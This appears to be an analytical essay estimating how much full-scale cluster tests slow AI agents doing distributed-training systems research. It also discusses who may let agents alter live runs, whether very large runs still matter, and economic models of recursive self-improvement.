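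Measurements from live runs can make the simulator more accurate. Production jobs already record step times, network traffic and failures, so collecting the data takes little extra work. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the same AI search could adjust a simulator until its results match the real system. This works best for recipes similar to those the cluster has already run. The simulator vTrain, for example, became much less accurate when its calibration runs covered a narrower range of parallelism schemes.

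Testing in the live run saves compute more than it saves time. Detecting a 1% gain by switching between two versions still takes about 17 hours.

### How the answer varies with the kind of change

The next table applies the formula to test times from earlier sections, for a job on 16,384 GPUs. It assumes that development and small tests take an engineer ten days and an agent one day, and that the cluster is available when they need it.

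| What the test has to show | Full-scale time | f | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new communication library starts and completes some steps | 1 hour | 0.4% | 9.6 |
| A setting makes steps 1% faster, measured in the live run | 17 hours | 7% | 6.3 |
| Recovery is 20% faster, with deliberate faults | 23 hours | 9% | 5.6 |
| Recovery is 20% faster, with faults that happen anyway | 9 days | 47% | 1.9 |
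| Failures are 20% rarer | 90 days | 90% | 1.1 |

Most of these tests are expensive but short, because thousands of GPUs work at the same time. As long as the cluster is available, they slow agents down much less than their price suggests. If the engineer and the agent each had to wait ten days for the cluster, the speed-up for the communication library would fall from 9.6x to 1.8x.

For recipe settings, the replies to the bottleneck argument work well. Simulators and emulators can filter out most bad candidates, and the rest can be measured during the live run. A gain of 20% or more shows up in a single comparison, so an agent that finds a badly matched recipe hardly needs the 17 hours. A new parallelism scheme takes longer to confirm because its losses usually don't match the old scheme's bit for bit.

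Collectives that span multiple nodes are harder to screen because PrismLLM does not capture congestion in the upper layers of the network. For these, the most useful test may be a short run on the real network, and an agent could prepare several variants to try in the same hour.

Checkpointing suits agents better because they can repeat the bitwise save-and-reload test for many layouts on one node, and the full-scale test of shared storage is short. Meta's emulator could also help agents find coordination problems at 100,000 ranks without using GPUs.

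How much full-scale testing slows an agent's work on failure handling depends largely on whether engineers can cause the fault on purpose. If they can, the agent gets its answer in about a day. If the change is meant to make failures rarer, the team has to wait and count real ones, so even an agent that writes the code instantly saves only ten days out of a hundred. Better screening can stop a bad idea early, but the team still has to count failures to find out whether a change works.

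The first large job on new hardware is the worst case for automation because nobody has telemetry from earlier runs and an emulator like PrismLLM needs the real chip. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) describes supporting such a job at Microsoft. The GPUs were among the first off the production line, and the processors, network cards and protocols were also new. Rare faults that earlier tests had missed appeared once training began at scale, so specialists had to watch the job around the clock.

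Lockwood argues that automation cannot handle error messages that nobody has seen before. This is true of fixed scripts but may be too pessimistic about agents that can read source code and compare logs. Still, an agent would often need the full cluster to reproduce a rare fault.

### Who lets an agent change a live run

An agent can use the live run as a test only if the company lets it restart or alter the job. Fixed programs can already make some of these changes. ByteRobust removes machines and reverts code to a version that has already worked, but it does so by following rules that engineers wrote beforehand. New code from an agent could corrupt the model for days before anyone noticed.

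The agents in the previous section had narrower powers. ATTUNE launches only short test jobs, and ASAP leaves the final decision to an engineer.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. He classed monitoring a training run as one of the easier tasks to automate because it is repetitive, but noted that it may need high reliability. One of the two most optimistic participants expected that within five years a model might even manage the next training run. The interviewees mostly had coding assistants in mind, so their answers reflect early expectations and are weak evidence about current agents.

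A company could divide the permissions by risk. It might let an agent restart an unchanged job or turn off a new feature, but require a person to approve new code. Waiting for approval would add to the time that agents can't shorten. In the example of a 1% faster setting, an eight-hour wait would increase the agent's total from 41 hours to 49 and reduce the speed-up from 6.3 to 5.2. That delay is small compared with the days of lost training that the check might prevent.

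### Whether very large runs still matter

All this matters less if companies stop running very large jobs, and Lockwood thinks such jobs have already become less important. His main example is an OpenAI model that he doesn't name but whose dates match GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at 15 times the price per token of GPT-4o, and by July the public could no longer use it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which he infers was trained on a smaller, older cluster, was far better received. He concludes that better methods now bring more progress than larger runs.

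Lockwood, who now works for the storage company VAST, also looked at data from a couple of dozen production training runs. The data suggest that companies prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days rather than very large ones for weeks or months. If so, full-scale tests need less compute. On 2,048 GPUs, the short comparison uses about 4,600 GPU-hours instead of 37,000. Engineers also get more chances to test between runs, and at Llama 3's failure rate, a 2,048-GPU job fails only about once a day.

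But a run can be short because it uses more GPUs. In Lockwood's own example, training that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000. The larger job has more problems with stragglers, start-up and the network, and leaves less time to fix them. A 17-hour comparison would take up about 2% of the month-long run but nearly a quarter of the three-day one. At the failure rate Meta measured on about 100,000 GPUs, the three-day run would also have around 240 failures.

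Lockwood calls his talk a mix of fact, extrapolation and editorial comment, and he doesn't say which companies the runs came from. Companies also continue to build very large clusters. Microsoft's Fairwater design connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs for synchronous training, and Amazon built Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips, to train future Anthropic models.

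Lockwood attributes these projects mostly to sunk cost, since Microsoft's plans for its Wisconsin site go back to 2023. That may explain why the companies finished the clusters, but they can still use them for very large jobs. Meta's work on fault-tolerant training at 100,000 GPUs, published in 2026, suggests that at least one company wants to run such jobs.

The supply of chips is growing too. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI, the world's total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a 3.3-fold increase each year. If the largest jobs stayed the same size, a full-scale test a year from now would need less than a third of the share of the total that it needs today. If the largest jobs grew as fast as the stock, the test's share would stay the same. The total doesn't show which is happening, because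 companies can spread new chips over many small jobs.

### What researchers say about compute as a limit

Three of the eight people Owen interviewed said a shortage of compute could hold back automation. They were mainly worried about the cost of the agents themselves, especially agents that run their own experiments, and thought companies might prefer to spend spare compute on other things. Two interviewees stressed the importance of organising distributed training, but nobody suggested a concrete way to test whether an AI system could do it. Owen rated the potential for automating this work as unclear, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is never published.

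*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses economics to examine whether AI systems could keep improving AI ever faster through better software alone. The answer depends on whether research labour can substitute for compute, so that agents could make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. If the two are complements instead, adding agents achieves little without more compute for experiments.

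Full-scale testing probably slows automated systems research to some extent. Agents can reduce the number of tests by screening changes better, but they can't find an unknown fault in a new network by reasoning alone.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

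a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, b is the percentage by which it speeds up when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower b. For example, if a is 0.4, b is 1.4 and c is 0.5, then a + bc is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If scarce compute lowers b to 1, a + bc falls to 0.9 and progress slows.

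By a rough estimate from the available data, acceleration requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual rise has been about 9% per point, though this figure seems to be increasing.

Cunningham and colleagues mention experimental compute as one possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, data, and the compute for training models and running agents. They don't distinguish small training runs from tests on the whole cluster. They define algorithmic efficiency as the training compute needed to reach a given capability, which doesn't clearly include faster training software, because a quicker all-reduce saves time without reducing the number of calculations. They ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on compute for experiments.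 Breaking that figure down by job size would help to show how much full-scale tests matter.

Two of the nine researchers discuss the paper in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list experiments as a possible bottleneck but, again, don't single out large systems tests.

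METR has also proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares what an AI system and a person must spend to achieve the same improvement. The costs include human labour, running the AI and compute for experiments, according to the technology site The Decoder. The early results come from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where experiments are cheap.

A full-scale test would narrow the relative cost gap between an engineer's change and an agent's. Suppose an engineer's work on a change costs $20,000, an agent's costs $200, and both changes need the short comparison, which costs $193,000. The agent's change is then only about 9% cheaper overall, even though the agent's work costs a hundredth as much.
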